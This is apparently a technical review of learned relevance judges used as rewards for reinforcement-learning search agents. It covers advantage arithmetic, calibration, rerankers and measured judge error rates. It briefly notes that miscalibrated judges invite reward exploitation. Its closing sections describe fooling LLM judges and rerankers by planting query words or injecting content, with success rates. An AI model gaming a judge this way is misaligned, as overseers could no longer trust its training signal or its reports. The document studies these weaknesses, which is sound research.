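# Learned judges of evidence relevance as rewards for tool-using agents: how their errors spread and how to detect them

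## Search agents, rewards and the place of a relevance judge

A search agent is a language model that can query a search tool, read the results and search again before it answers. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare this method with two older ones: prompts that prescribe a fixed search routine, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded searches. They argue that both older methods adapt poorly to tasks the designers did not foresee.

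In some training set-ups, part of the agent's reward comes from a relevance judge, a learned model that scores whether a retrieved document or other tool output helps with the task. The judge may be a reranker (a model that sorts search results) or a general language model given grading instructions.

### One question through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes full records of several attempts. In one, the model must name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born. It writes a short plan, then a search query about the perfume between special markers. When it writes the closing marker, the software pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text. One passage names Britney Spears, so the model searches for her birthplace and receives a biography that gives McComb, Mississippi. It then runs an unnecessary search for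 McComb's location before answering correctly. A comparison model that learned to reason without a search tool guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including all queries, tool outputs and the final answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes it formally. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, which consists of some reasoning and a query, and the tool returns passages as the observation $o_t$. The history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ contains all earlier actions and observations. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ represents the agent as a probability distribution over possible next actions given that history, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Because the software samples from this distribution, the same question can produce a specific query in one attempt and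 a vague one in the next, and training uses this variation.

The trajectory includes retrieved passages that the policy did not write, so Jin and colleagues exclude them from the update and train only on the model's own words. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 across seven question-answering benchmarks with this exclusion and 0.343 without it.

### What a reward for the answer leaves out

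Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer: 1 if it matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues chose this rule over a learned reward model because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining a reward model adds computation and complexity. Search-R1 scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for a model of the same size that retrieves once and then answers, without reinforcement learning. Search-R1 is therefore the natural baseline for any claim that a relevance judge improves training.

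Another of the printed trajectories shows its weakness. The question is who directed a film in which Steve Cochran appeared with another actor, identified only by his role as Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television series "Bonanza". The first query finds the actor, Ray Teal. Three more queries, one of them a word-for-word repeat, fail to find the film, and the model answers Sam Peckinpah instead of the reference answer, Louis King. The reward is 0, the same as if the model had never found Ray Teal, although finding him got it halfway to the answer.

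*SOAR* (2026) describes a case of the opposite fault, in which Search-R1 never retrieved the key evidence, made up the missing fact and still received the full reward because its answer was right. *ABSeeker* (2026) notes both faults, with useful steps in a failed trajectory receiving no credit and flawed steps in a successful one receiving as much as the good steps.

String matching adds its own errors. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the Search-R1 agent retrieved a passage that describes the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer", but the reference answer was "The Blue Album", so a defensible answer counted as a failure.

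### The advantage, worked by hand

How much damage this does depends on how the reward enters the update. Many search agents, among them *ReSearch* (2025), learn through Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of $G$ trajectories for the same question and gives each one an advantage, the signed number by which the update reinforces or discourages it:

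$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four attempts at the perfume question ends in the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. With the population standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) includes in the formula, the denominator is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here and changes the advantages to +1.5 and −0.5 without changing their order.

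With an outcome reward, every word the model wrote in a trajectory gets the same advantage. The unnecessary third search in the successful attempt gets +1.73. If a query in one of the failed attempts had correctly identified Britney Spears, it would get −0.58, so the update would make a good search less likely.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the division has the side effect of producing large advantages in groups with nearly uniform results, because their standard deviation is small. A single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes among eight gets +1.

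When all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The advantages are also zero when all attempts succeed. In such a tied group, the outcome reward provides no training signal, even if the attempts differ greatly in what they found.

Tied groups can fill most of a training batch. *EviBack* (2026) examined the first eight steps of a Search-R1 run, using a small model of 1.7 billion parameters and eight attempts per question. Of 512 groups, 353 had no correct answers and 21 had only correct answers, leaving 138 (27%) with a mix. Hand labels for a sample of 240 zero-reward attempts suggest that about 64.5% lacked sufficient or unambiguous evidence, 18.9% had the evidence but gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 16.7% were right in substance but failed on wording.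 A stronger model, or the same model later in training, would presumably produce fewer groups with no correct answers.

Jin and colleagues train their search agents by default with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. In PPO, a second network estimates the expected reward, and this estimate replaces GRPO's group mean. In their comparison, GRPO learned faster but sometimes collapsed after many steps.

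### Paying for evidence

A process reward is given for an intermediate step, such as one search. The crudest version rewards the agent for searching at all. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) begins training with a short stage in which any attempt with at least one search earns 0.5, whatever the search returns. Without this stage, the Llama model stopped retrieving and answered every question directly.

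Other designs reward what the search found. In *SIGHT* (2026), an attempt with a wrong answer still receives 0.2 if the evidence that the model extracted contains the reference answer. This requires only a text comparison, not a learned judge, but it works badly for the first step of a two-step question. The passage on "Curious", as Jin and colleagues print it, names Spears but not McComb, the reference answer, so a text comparison would give it no reward even though the agent needed it to write the second query. The answer string can also appear in a passage unrelated to the question.

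Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use annotations to avoid both problems. They built 14,000 questions from known relations between Wikipedia entries and recorded the passages that support each step. They reward each attempt according to the share of steps whose passages it retrieved. *EG-GRPO* (2026) similarly rewards each required piece of evidence once, when a search first retrieves it.

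Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, so their outcome rewards are tied, but one attempt found half the evidence. In one variant, Huang and colleagues multiply the evidence share by 0.25 and add it to the outcome reward, which gives 0.125, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if only the first had answered correctly, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. In a tied group, the evidence score alone therefore determines the direction of the update.

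Using a 4-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues raised the average F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) from 51.25 with the outcome reward alone to 52.64 by adding the bonus, and to 54.34 by assigning the credit to the query that found the evidence. On 1,200 separate questions, the average share of required evidence that the agent retrieved rose from 27.5% to 32.0%. Given equal evidence, the agent's answers were not consistently better, so the gain seems to come from finding more evidence rather than reading it better.

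Ties explain only part of the benefit of query-level credit. Restricting the credit to tied groups lowered performance by 2.27 points, and removing it from tied groups lowered performance by 0.32 points, although both changes also reduced the total amount of credit. The benefit is also not guaranteed, since Huang and colleagues cite an earlier empirical study that found limited gains from retrieval rewards.

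These results rely on recorded supporting passages, so they indicate what an evidence reward can achieve when its verdicts are mostly right. They don't show what happens with a learned judge. Most questions that a developer might want to train on come without a list of supporting passages, so a relevance judge is needed to distinguish useful passages from useless ones.

### Four verdicts and two rates

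Evaluating a judge requires gold labels, which are trusted relevance verdicts taken from human annotators or from known supporting passages. Comparing a yes-or-no judgement with a gold label has four possible outcomes. The numbers below are an invented example with 100 passages, 20 of them relevant.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Passage is relevant | true positive: 16 | false negative: 4 |
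| Passage is irrelevant | false positive: 8 | true negative: 72 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of relevant outputs that the judge accepts, here 16 of 20, or 0.8. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of irrelevant outputs that it accepts, here 8 of 80, or 0.1.

The effect of an FPR of 0.1 depends on how rare relevant evidence is. In the table, 8 of the 24 accepted passages are irrelevant. If only 10 of the 100 passages were relevant, the same judge would accept 8 relevant and 9 irrelevant ones, and more than half of its rewards would go to irrelevant passages. Search agents do operate where relevant evidence is this rare. On Huang and colleagues' 1,200 questions, the agent trained only on outcomes finished 616 without finding all the evidence for even one step.

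### Calibration and discrimination

Many judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Two separate qualities of these scores matter, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often outputs are relevant, so that about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are relevant. Discrimination is the ability to rank relevant outputs above irrelevant ones.

A judge can be well calibrated without discriminating between relevant and irrelevant passages, or the reverse. Suppose three passages in a set of ten are relevant. Judge A scores every passage 0.3. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, since 30% of the passages with that score are relevant, but it has no discrimination. Judge B scores the three relevant passages 0.95 and the seven irrelevant ones 0.90. It ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, since 90% of the passages scored 0.90 should be relevant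 and none are.

Now suppose the judge's score is the whole reward for four attempts with one search each, and only one search succeeded. Judge A scores all four the same, so there is no update. Judge B gives rewards of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, which again produce advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as from a perfect judge. Comparisons within a group therefore depend on how well the judge discriminates between results for the same question, which is harder than it may sound. A judge may easily separate a page on perfume from a page on volcanoes but fail to separate two pages on Britney Spears, only one of which gives her birthplace.

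Calibration matters when the score is used for more than ranking. With a cut-off at 0.5, Judge B accepts all ten passages, so its TPR and FPR are both 1. If the reward adds up scores over a trajectory, three useless searches earn 2.70 and one useful search earns 0.95. Such a reward encourages exploitation, which is behaviour that earns reward through the judge's errors and not by finding useful evidence.

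### From a score to a habit

A relevance judge scores a tool's output, and that score affects the agent's reward, then its advantage, and finally its behaviour. In the "Bonanza" example, the search returns the passage on Ray Teal and the judge scores it as helpful. The score raises the reward of an attempt that would otherwise have earned 0 above its group's mean, so the update makes similar first queries more likely. A false positive has the same effect, because the advantage is calculated from the rewards alone, without reference to the passage.

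*DeepSeekMath* notes that reinforcement-learning algorithms of this kind treat the reward signal as fully correct, though nobody can guarantee that it is reliable in complex tasks. Its example is PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step verdicts on mathematical solutions, in which about 20% of the labels are wrong even though trained annotators made them carefully.

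## How relevance judges are built and what they are asked

A relevance judge's verdict depends on the question its developer asks and the texts it receives. "Relevant" can mean that a search result is on the topic of the query, helps to answer the user's question, is new to the agent, or resembles the known answer. The perfume question, whose reference answer is McComb, Mississippi, shows how a result can be relevant in one of these senses but not in another.

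| Search result | On the query's topic | Helps with the question | New to the agent | Resembles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures for the perfume | yes | no | yes | no |
| Passage naming Britney Spears | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same passage, returned again | yes | yes | no | no |
| Biography that gives McComb | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Passage on McComb's location, found afterwards | yes | no | yes | yes |

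The sales figures and the repeated passage are invented, and the other rows follow the trajectory that Jin and colleagues printed. A judge asked whether each result is on topic accepts all five. A judge asked whether each result resembles the answer rejects the passage naming Spears and accepts the one on McComb's location, even though that passage came too late to matter.

For a search engine, relevance depends on the passage and the query, but usefulness also depends on the task. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must name the actor born on 15 February 1914 who stars in "An Annapolis Story". The agent suspects Kevin McCarthy and searches for his date of birth, but leaves out the word "actor". The search returns a page on the American politician Kevin McCarthy, born in 1965. The page fits the query well because it has the right name and a date of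 birth, but it leads the agent to drop the correct answer.

### Signals that need no learned judge

The signal that needs the least compute is answer match, which is 1 if a passage contains the reference answer as a string and 0 otherwise. It needs almost none because no language model has to read the passage. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) labels documents this way and then computes Hit@k, which is 1 if any of the first k documents contains the answer. It uses the labels to train a ranker, the component that selects and orders documents for the agent, and not to reward the agent itself.

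Answer match does carry information. In a preliminary experiment, Zeng and colleagues moved every document containing the reference answer to the top of the agent's search results. The average F1 score over seven benchmarks rose from 0.546 to 0.626 for a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 0.440 to 0.558 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Some of this gain may come from showing the agent the answer, which no search engine could do without knowing the answer.

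Like the text comparison in *SIGHT*, answer match misses useful documents from the early steps of a multi-step question. So when no candidate document contains the answer, Zeng and colleagues use the quality of the agent's final answer instead. An irrelevant document is most likely to match by chance when the answer is "yes" or a common year.

Evidence coverage relies on annotations instead. If $S$ is the set of annotated supporting passages for a question and $R$ is the set of passages that the agent retrieved, then

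$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S|}$$

An agent that finds the passage on "Curious" but not the biography has a coverage of 0.5. Huang and colleagues used a version of this measure as their reward, counting reasoning steps instead of passages. Each check is a simple lookup, but someone has to produce the annotations first. Coverage also gives no credit for a different page that states the same fact. That matters little in a fixed collection of Wikipedia passages but probably a good deal on the open web, where many pages repeat the same facts.

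### Language models with a rubric

A developer who has no annotations can give a general language model the texts to grade and written grading instructions, called a rubric. Such a judge can answer any of the four questions, and it can read the whole trajectory before answering. It also takes a lot of compute, because the model must process a history that grows with every search and then write out a verdict.

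The rubric in SmartSearch measures usefulness. The judge receives the user's question, the reference answer and the trajectory up to and including the current search results. It returns a score and a short explanation. The score is 1 if the aim of the query was necessary and the results contain the answer to that query, and 0 otherwise. The results must answer the query completely, though they don't have to settle the user's question, and they must be about the exact entity the agent was looking for, not just related ones.

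If the model follows this rubric, it should accept the passage above that names Spears, even though the passage doesn't mention McComb. It should reject the search for McComb's location, because the agent didn't need it, and the page on the wrong Kevin McCarthy, because of the rule on exact entities.

Wen and colleagues use a rule to check novelty. The software counts how many documents from the current search also appeared in earlier results and marks the query as redundant if the count exceeds a threshold. A search scores 1 only if it passes both this rule and the model's check. Adding the rule can only remove searches that the model would have accepted, so neither the false-positive rate nor the true-positive rate can exceed that of the model alone.

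*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang et al., AAAI 2026) uses a prompted judge for a narrower purpose. The paper trains a 7-billion-parameter agent to search the live web with advanced operators, which restrict a search to one site, for example, or to a range of dates. Without a reward for operators, the agent used them less than 10% of the time. Rewarding any query that contained one raised this to more than 75%, but this rule doesn't measure whether the operator helped.

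They therefore add what they call a retrieval-precision reward, which comes from a larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. This judge reads the reference answer and the agent's whole response and returns two binary verdicts. One, $z$, is whether the final answer is correct. The other, $c$, is whether the advanced search syntax contributed to the quality of the retrieval. With the weights that Dai and colleagues chose, a correctly formatted attempt normally earns

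$$R = 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F_1$$

where $F_1$ is the F1 score of the final answer. (An attempt for which this comes to 0 still earns 0.1 if it used an operator, and a badly formatted attempt earns −1.) Despite its name, the reward does not score individual passages, and at most 0.2 of the total depends on retrieval. An attempt with an entirely wrong answer but well-chosen operators earns 0.2. An attempt with a perfect answer and no helpful operators earns 0.8.

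Adding this judge to the operator rule raised the average F1 score from 50.6 to 55.1 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of two-step questions, and from 64.6 to 73.1 on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The score fell from 41.4 to 40.1 on Natural Questions and from 79.0 to 77.5 on TriviaQA, where a single search is often enough, and barely changed on two other benchmarks. The reward combined the verdicts on the answer and on the retrieval, so the experiment can't show which produced the gains. Because the verdict on the answer carries twice the weight, the experiment is weak evidence for rewarding relevance.

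### Smaller models trained to judge

Compute becomes a serious constraint when the judge has to score every search in every attempt. A batch of 512 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, needs 12,288 verdicts for a single update. Some developers therefore have a large model grade a sample of searches and train a smaller model to reproduce its grades.

Wen and colleagues do this with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, which both scores queries and rewrites the ones it rejects. When they used the teacher for both tasks instead, the agent's average F1 score rose by less than one point, while the time per sample grew almost fivefold. This is one of the few comparisons in which researchers changed the judge and then measured the agent. It doesn't isolate the effect of judging, because the quality of the rewritten queries also changed.

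SmartSearch uses the scores to adjust the outcome reward in its final stage, reinforcement learning. A correct answer receives 1 minus a small deduction for each search that scored 0, and a wrong answer receives a small credit for each search that scored 1, with limits on both adjustments. GRPO reached an average F1 of 44.7 over four benchmarks with the ordinary reward and 45.9 with the adjusted reward. Also rewriting rejected queries during training raised the average to 47.2.

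The same judge had a larger effect in an earlier stage, when the agent learned by imitating recorded searches. Keeping only trajectories in which every search scored 1 raised F1 from 38.2 to 40.9, although it left only 60% of the training data. Such a filter uses the judge once, on a fixed set of trajectories, so the agent cannot adapt to the judge's errors during filtering.

In *SRR-Judge*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, to rate search steps from 1 to 5. The judge reads the user's question, the history so far, and the agent's next thought and query. It returns a rating, an explanation, and a rewritten thought and query. The rubric covers the clarity and logical structure of the reasoning, the choice of query, and how well the step covers the question. The judge sees no reference answer. It is not strictly a relevance judge, because it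 rates the agent's reasoning and query before the search has run and so never assesses the evidence itself.

One of their examples shows the difference. The agent must identify an artist who was briefly married to a colloquial poet with an engineering background and who later founded an art school in a village. It proposes to search for poets born between 1938 and 1941. SRR-Judge rates this query 3, notes that it omits the poet's engineering background, and supplies a version that includes it. The new query is sensible, but neither it nor several further searches for the poet find a direct match. The agent makes its breakthrough at the tenth step, when the judge suggests searching for the school instead. A judge that read the results could have marked each of the earlier searches as a failure.

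A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated each step five times, and the majority rating became the training label. Zhang and colleagues then removed trajectories whose average rating conflicted with the correctness of the final answer. Only nine steps had the lowest rating, so the team created 10,000 more by attaching unrelated steps to existing histories. The judge was therefore trained on many steps that are obviously out of place but very few natural examples of a very poor step.

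The average rating of a trajectory correlated at 0.479 with the correctness of its answer, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than the teacher model's correlation, perhaps because the filter had favoured ratings that agreed with the outcome. First-step ratings were less informative than last-step ratings. Zhang and colleagues argue that no judge of this kind could come close to 1, because the answer also depends on what the search engine returns and on chance.

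They used the judge to pick the best of several candidate steps and rewrite weak ones, which produced trajectories for further fine-tuning. They did not use the ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning, which they considered too costly on the live web. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, the agent trained on the judge's trajectories answered 15.1% correctly, compared with 13.9% for an agent whose training trajectories were chosen only by their final answers. On two other benchmarks the gains were 3.7 and 3.2 points. These gains reflect the rewriting as well as the ratings.

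The judge's value also depended on the agent. When SRR-Judge revised the steps of DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than itself, accuracy fell from 20.7% to 17.0% on BrowseComp and by about 6 points on each of the other two benchmarks.

### Rerankers and a reward built on one

A reranker takes two texts and returns a single number for how well they match. Search engines use it to reorder results by scoring each passage against the query. It writes no explanation and usually needs only one pass through a fairly small model, so it uses much less compute than a language model that reasons about a rubric. The developer controls what it measures mainly by choosing which texts to pair. The score measures topic when a passage is paired with the agent's query, and resemblance to the reference answer when it is paired with that answer.

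Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, chose the reference answer. The table compares their design with the others.

| Signal | What it reads | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | reference answer, passage | 0 or 1 | text search |
| Evidence coverage | annotated and retrieved passages | share from 0 to 1 | lookup, after annotation |
| Reranker (Li and colleagues) | reference answer, tool output | score, cut at 0.7 | one pass through a small model |
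| Trained query scorer (Wen and colleagues) | question, reference answer, history with results | 0 or 1, explanation | written reply from a 3B model for each search |
| Prompted judge (Dai and colleagues) | reference answer, whole response | two verdicts, 0 or 1 | one call to a 30B model for each attempt |
| SRR-Judge (Zhang and colleagues) | question, history, next thought and query | 1 to 5, explanation, rewrite | written reply from a 32B model for each step |

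Most of these signals require the reference answer. It is available during training, where the outcome reward also requires it, but the same judge cannot check the agent's searches when real users ask questions with no known answer.

In ReSeek, the agent itself writes "Yes" or "No" after each search to record whether the results are useful, and this verdict stays in its history. After a "No", its instructions require it to search again instead of answering. During training, a reranker called bge-reranker-large scores the tool output against the reference answer. The target verdict is "Yes" if the score is above 0.7 and "No" otherwise.

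The agent receives 0.3 for each verdict that matches the target. It loses 0.6 if it accepts text that the reranker rejects, and 0.3 if it rejects text that the reranker accepts. It receives 1 for a final answer that exactly matches the reference. If an agent makes three searches, agrees with the reranker on all three and then answers correctly, it receives 0.9 for its verdicts and 1 for its answer, before a slight discount for later steps.

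The unequal penalties make the agent cautious, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let $p$ be the probability that the reranker accepts the text. The expected rewards for the two verdicts are

$$\text{Yes: } 0.3p - 0.6(1-p) = 0.9p - 0.6$$

$$\text{No: } 0.3(1-p) - 0.3p = 0.3 - 0.6p$$

"Yes" is the better choice only if $p$ is above 0.6. With equal penalties of 0.3 the boundary would be 0.5.

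The agent receives this reward for correctly assessing its results, whether or not they are useful. It gets the same reward for labeling a useless result "No" as for labeling a useful one "Yes". An error by the reranker therefore trains the agent to assess evidence incorrectly.

Comparing results with the final answer makes such errors likely on multi-step questions. One example in ReSeek asks for the birth date of the creator of "Saddle Rash", an animated show. The first search reveals that the creator is Loren Bouchard but not when he was born. In the introduction, Li and colleagues describe this result as useful but insufficient. In the full record of the attempt, however, the agent judges it "No", as one would also expect from comparing a text about the show with a date. The agent then uses Bouchard's name from the rejected text in its next query and answers correctly. The mistaken label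 does no harm here because the agent would also have searched again if it had judged the result useful but incomplete.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may weaken where useful evidence relates only indirectly to the answer, and their results are consistent with this. They report exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference string, for a 3-billion-parameter agent. Average exact match over eight benchmarks is 0.297 when the agent writes verdicts but is not rewarded for them, and 0.312 when it is. Most of the gain comes from Natural Questions (0.370 to 0.415) and PopQA (0.405 to 0.434), where one passage can usually supply the answer, and from Bamboogle, a multi-step benchmark where the improvement amounts to about four questions. On the other three multi-step benchmarks, the reward adds at most 0.005.

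### What the reranker adds to string matching

Li and colleagues also replaced the reranker with substitutes that need less compute. In the string-matching version, a rule checks whether the final answer appears in the retrieved text and rewards or penalises the agent's verdict accordingly. The table also includes two agents, from a separate experiment, that received no reward for their verdicts.

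| Training signal | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only, no verdicts | 0.288 |
| Verdicts without a reward for them | 0.297 |
| "None" (no reranker) | 0.259 |
| String matching | 0.301 |
| Qwen reranker | 0.311 |
| bge-reranker-large | 0.312 |

The large rise in the reranker experiment, from 0.259 to 0.312, starts from the "None" version, which is a poor baseline for either string matching or the rerankers. Its 0.259 is well below the 0.288 that the agent reaches with the answer reward alone. It is also below the 0.297 for verdicts without a reward, which is what one would expect "no reranker" to mean. Li and colleagues don't explain how the "None" version rewarded verdicts or why it did so badly.

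String matching scores 0.013 higher than the answer-only agent, and bge-reranker-large scores 0.024 higher. String matching takes almost no compute, yet it achieves more than half of the improvement. The learned judge adds 0.011 over string matching, or roughly one more correct answer per hundred questions. This difference is probably real, since the reported standard deviations are 0.002 and 0.003, but the 0.001 difference between the two rerankers is not distinguishable from chance.

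Both the rule and the reranker compare the retrieved text with an answer. The gap between them may be small partly because the answers in these benchmarks are mostly short names, dates and places that a string search can find. A reranker helps more when the same fact appears in different words. The experiment also doesn't show what a judge of usefulness would add, since neither version measures whether a passage helps with an intermediate step.

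The size of the penalties mattered about as much as the choice of judge. With the same reranker but equal penalties of 0.3, the average was 0.302, almost the same as for string matching. When Li and colleagues reversed the penalties, so that the penalty was 0.6 for rejecting useful text and 0.3 for accepting useless text, the average fell to 0.293. By the calculation above, an agent trained with the reversed penalties should say "Yes" whenever $p$ exceeds 0.4. The agent did better when the penalties discouraged accepting text than when they encouraged it.

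Li and colleagues also chose the cut-off of 0.7 by experiment. They varied it from 0.40 to 0.80 and found the best average, 31.2%, at 0.70, with stable results between 0.68 and 0.75. They take this as a sign of robustness, though the stable range covers less than a fifth of the range they tried. The best average is also the paper's main result, which suggests they chose the cut-off on the same benchmarks they used for the final evaluation. If so, the reported advantage over string matching, which has no cut-off to tune, is slightly overstated.

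This sweep comes closest of the experiments described here to varying a judge's errors in a controlled way. Raising the cut-off makes the reranker accept fewer texts, so its true-positive and false-positive rates cannot rise. The sweep shows that the agent's accuracy depends on the cut-off. But Li and colleagues did not compare the reranker's verdicts with gold labels at any cut-off, so the sweep does not show how many useful passages the reranker rejected at 0.7 or how many useless ones it accepted.

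## The errors that relevance judges make

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have compared many language-model judges with gold labels to find out whether a model can replace the people who label passages for their evaluations. Because no agent learns from the labels in these studies, they show which errors a judge makes on a fixed set of passages, but not how those errors affect training.

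Most of the studies draw on TREC, a series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. For its Deep Learning tracks, human assessors graded passages against short queries on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 means that the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A 2 means that it contains some answer, which may be unclear or hidden among other text. A 1 means that the passage seems related to the query but doesn't answer it, and a 0 means that it is unrelated. For yes-or-no judgments, the studies count grades 2 and 3 as relevant.

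The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which judge and assessor agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its proportion of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose each accepts a third of the passages and they agree on 79%. Random labels would agree on (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56 of the passages, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.52, where perfect agreement would give 1.

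### Overrating

A judge overrates a passage when it grades it higher than the human assessor did. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the 2019 and 2020 tracks. With yes-or-no verdicts on the 2019 passages, Qwen-3-8B overrated 20.6% and underrated 6.1%, and Gemma-3-4B overrated 37.8% and underrated 3.7%. Llama-3.2-3B had the most balanced errors, overrating 18.8% and underrating 11.1%. On the four-grade scale, the four models overrated between 47% and 62% of the passages. Most of these errors were small, since irrelevant passages often received a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

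These percentages are of all passages, including the relevant ones, so they understate the false-positive rate. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate that rate. The researchers gave nine models from 2023 and 2024 a total of 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks. One prompt asked only for a grade and another also asked for an explanation. The rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

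| Judge | Prompt | Share accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | | 33% | | |
| GPT-4o | grade only | 32% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | grade only | 53% | 90% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | with explanation | 31% | 64% | 15% |
| Claude-3 Opus | with explanation | 50% | 88% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | grade only | 63% | 93% | 48% |
| Command-R+ | grade only | 84% | 99% | 77% |

Asking GPT-4 for an explanation cut its false-positive rate by more than half, but it then missed over a third of the relevant passages. The change mainly made the judge stricter. Cohere's Command-R+ labeled about three quarters of the irrelevant passages as relevant.

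A third of the passages in this collection were relevant, which is a larger share than a search agent usually sees. If only 10 of 100 passages were relevant and each judge's error rates stayed the same, GPT-4o would accept about 7 relevant passages and 13 irrelevant ones. Command-R+ would accept all 10 relevant passages and 69 irrelevant ones.

Discarding the verdicts a model is unsure about is unlikely to filter out its errors. Yu and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned to the grade it gave. On the 2019 passages, Gemma's average was 0.987 for correct acceptances and 0.989 for false ones. Llama showed the widest gap, 0.902 against 0.881, which is still too small to separate good verdicts from bad.

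They also had the models choose the better of two passages, presenting each pair in both orders. This method needs no cut-off, and a judge that inflates every grade can still pick the better passage. On 24% to 45% of the pairs, the models chose a different passage when the order changed. This happened in nearly a third of the pairs that combined one of the best passages for a query with an irrelevant one. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

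Length also affects the grades. Yu and colleagues had another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rewrite passages without changing their meaning. All four judges tended to give summaries lower grades than the originals. Longer versions raised the grades of poor passages but sometimes lowered those of good ones. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference. Gemini checked its own rewrites for changes in meaning, so it may have missed some summaries that lost a detail relevant to the query.

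### Query words in irrelevant text

Alaofi and colleagues read through the disagreements and noticed that the wrongly accepted passages often contained words from the query without answering it. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

Such a difference could have other causes, so they tested the effect by placing query text in passages that could not be relevant, including some made of random words. With the grade-only prompt, GPT-4 gave the highest grade to about 26% of the random-word passages that contained the full query. In real passages that both GPT-4 and the assessors had rejected, the query text mostly raised the grade to 1. It had little effect on GPT-4o's grades, particularly for random-word passages.

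The weakness varies greatly among small models too. Yu and colleagues found that Gemma gave the highest grade to most irrelevant passages that contained the full query, while Mistral-7B and Qwen were fairly robust. They also tested the reverse case, adding a sentence that answered the query without using any of its words. Most models then gave a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. They see this as a failure to recognise relevance without shared words, but only the 1s are clearly wrong, because a passage with one sentence that answers the query and is otherwise irrelevant fits the usual description of a 2.

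Tamber and Lin (2025) found lower rates in *Illusions of Relevance*. In their tests on the 2019 and 2020 tracks, GPT-4o accepted at most 1% of the unrelated passages that contained query text. Adding the query had more effect on borderline passages, raising 46% of those that GPT-4o had scored 2 to a 3. Llama-3.1 8B also did well on ordinary queries, but it accepted between 25% and 40% of the unrelated passages when the queries came from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, possibly because a passage that repeats a claim can look like evidence for it.

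Rerankers were even weaker. Tamber and Lin inserted query text into unrelated passages and measured how often such a passage outranked about a hundred real search results. For four rerankers on the TREC queries, the rate ranged from 0% to 39%, depending on the model and how they inserted the text. For one of them, MonoT5-large, the rate reached 99% on a collection of claims about climate change. These rates don't apply directly to ReSeek's reranker, which compares results with the reference answer instead of a query, but a passage that merely mentions the answer might mislead it in the same way.

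Kappa only partly predicts this flaw. Across the combinations of model and prompt in Alaofi and colleagues' study, kappa correlated at −0.68 with the average error on passages containing planted query text, so judges that agreed more with humans tended to make smaller errors on these passages. However, judges given the grade-only prompt agreed well with humans but were still markedly susceptible to query words.

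### Content injection

Content injection means adding text to a page to influence how a search engine or a judge treats it, or to place unwanted text in a page that ranks well. To study the second kind, Tamber and Lin added unrelated sentences to relevant passages. GPT-4o still gave these passages the highest grade in 31% to 56% of cases and a grade of at least 2 in more than 90%.

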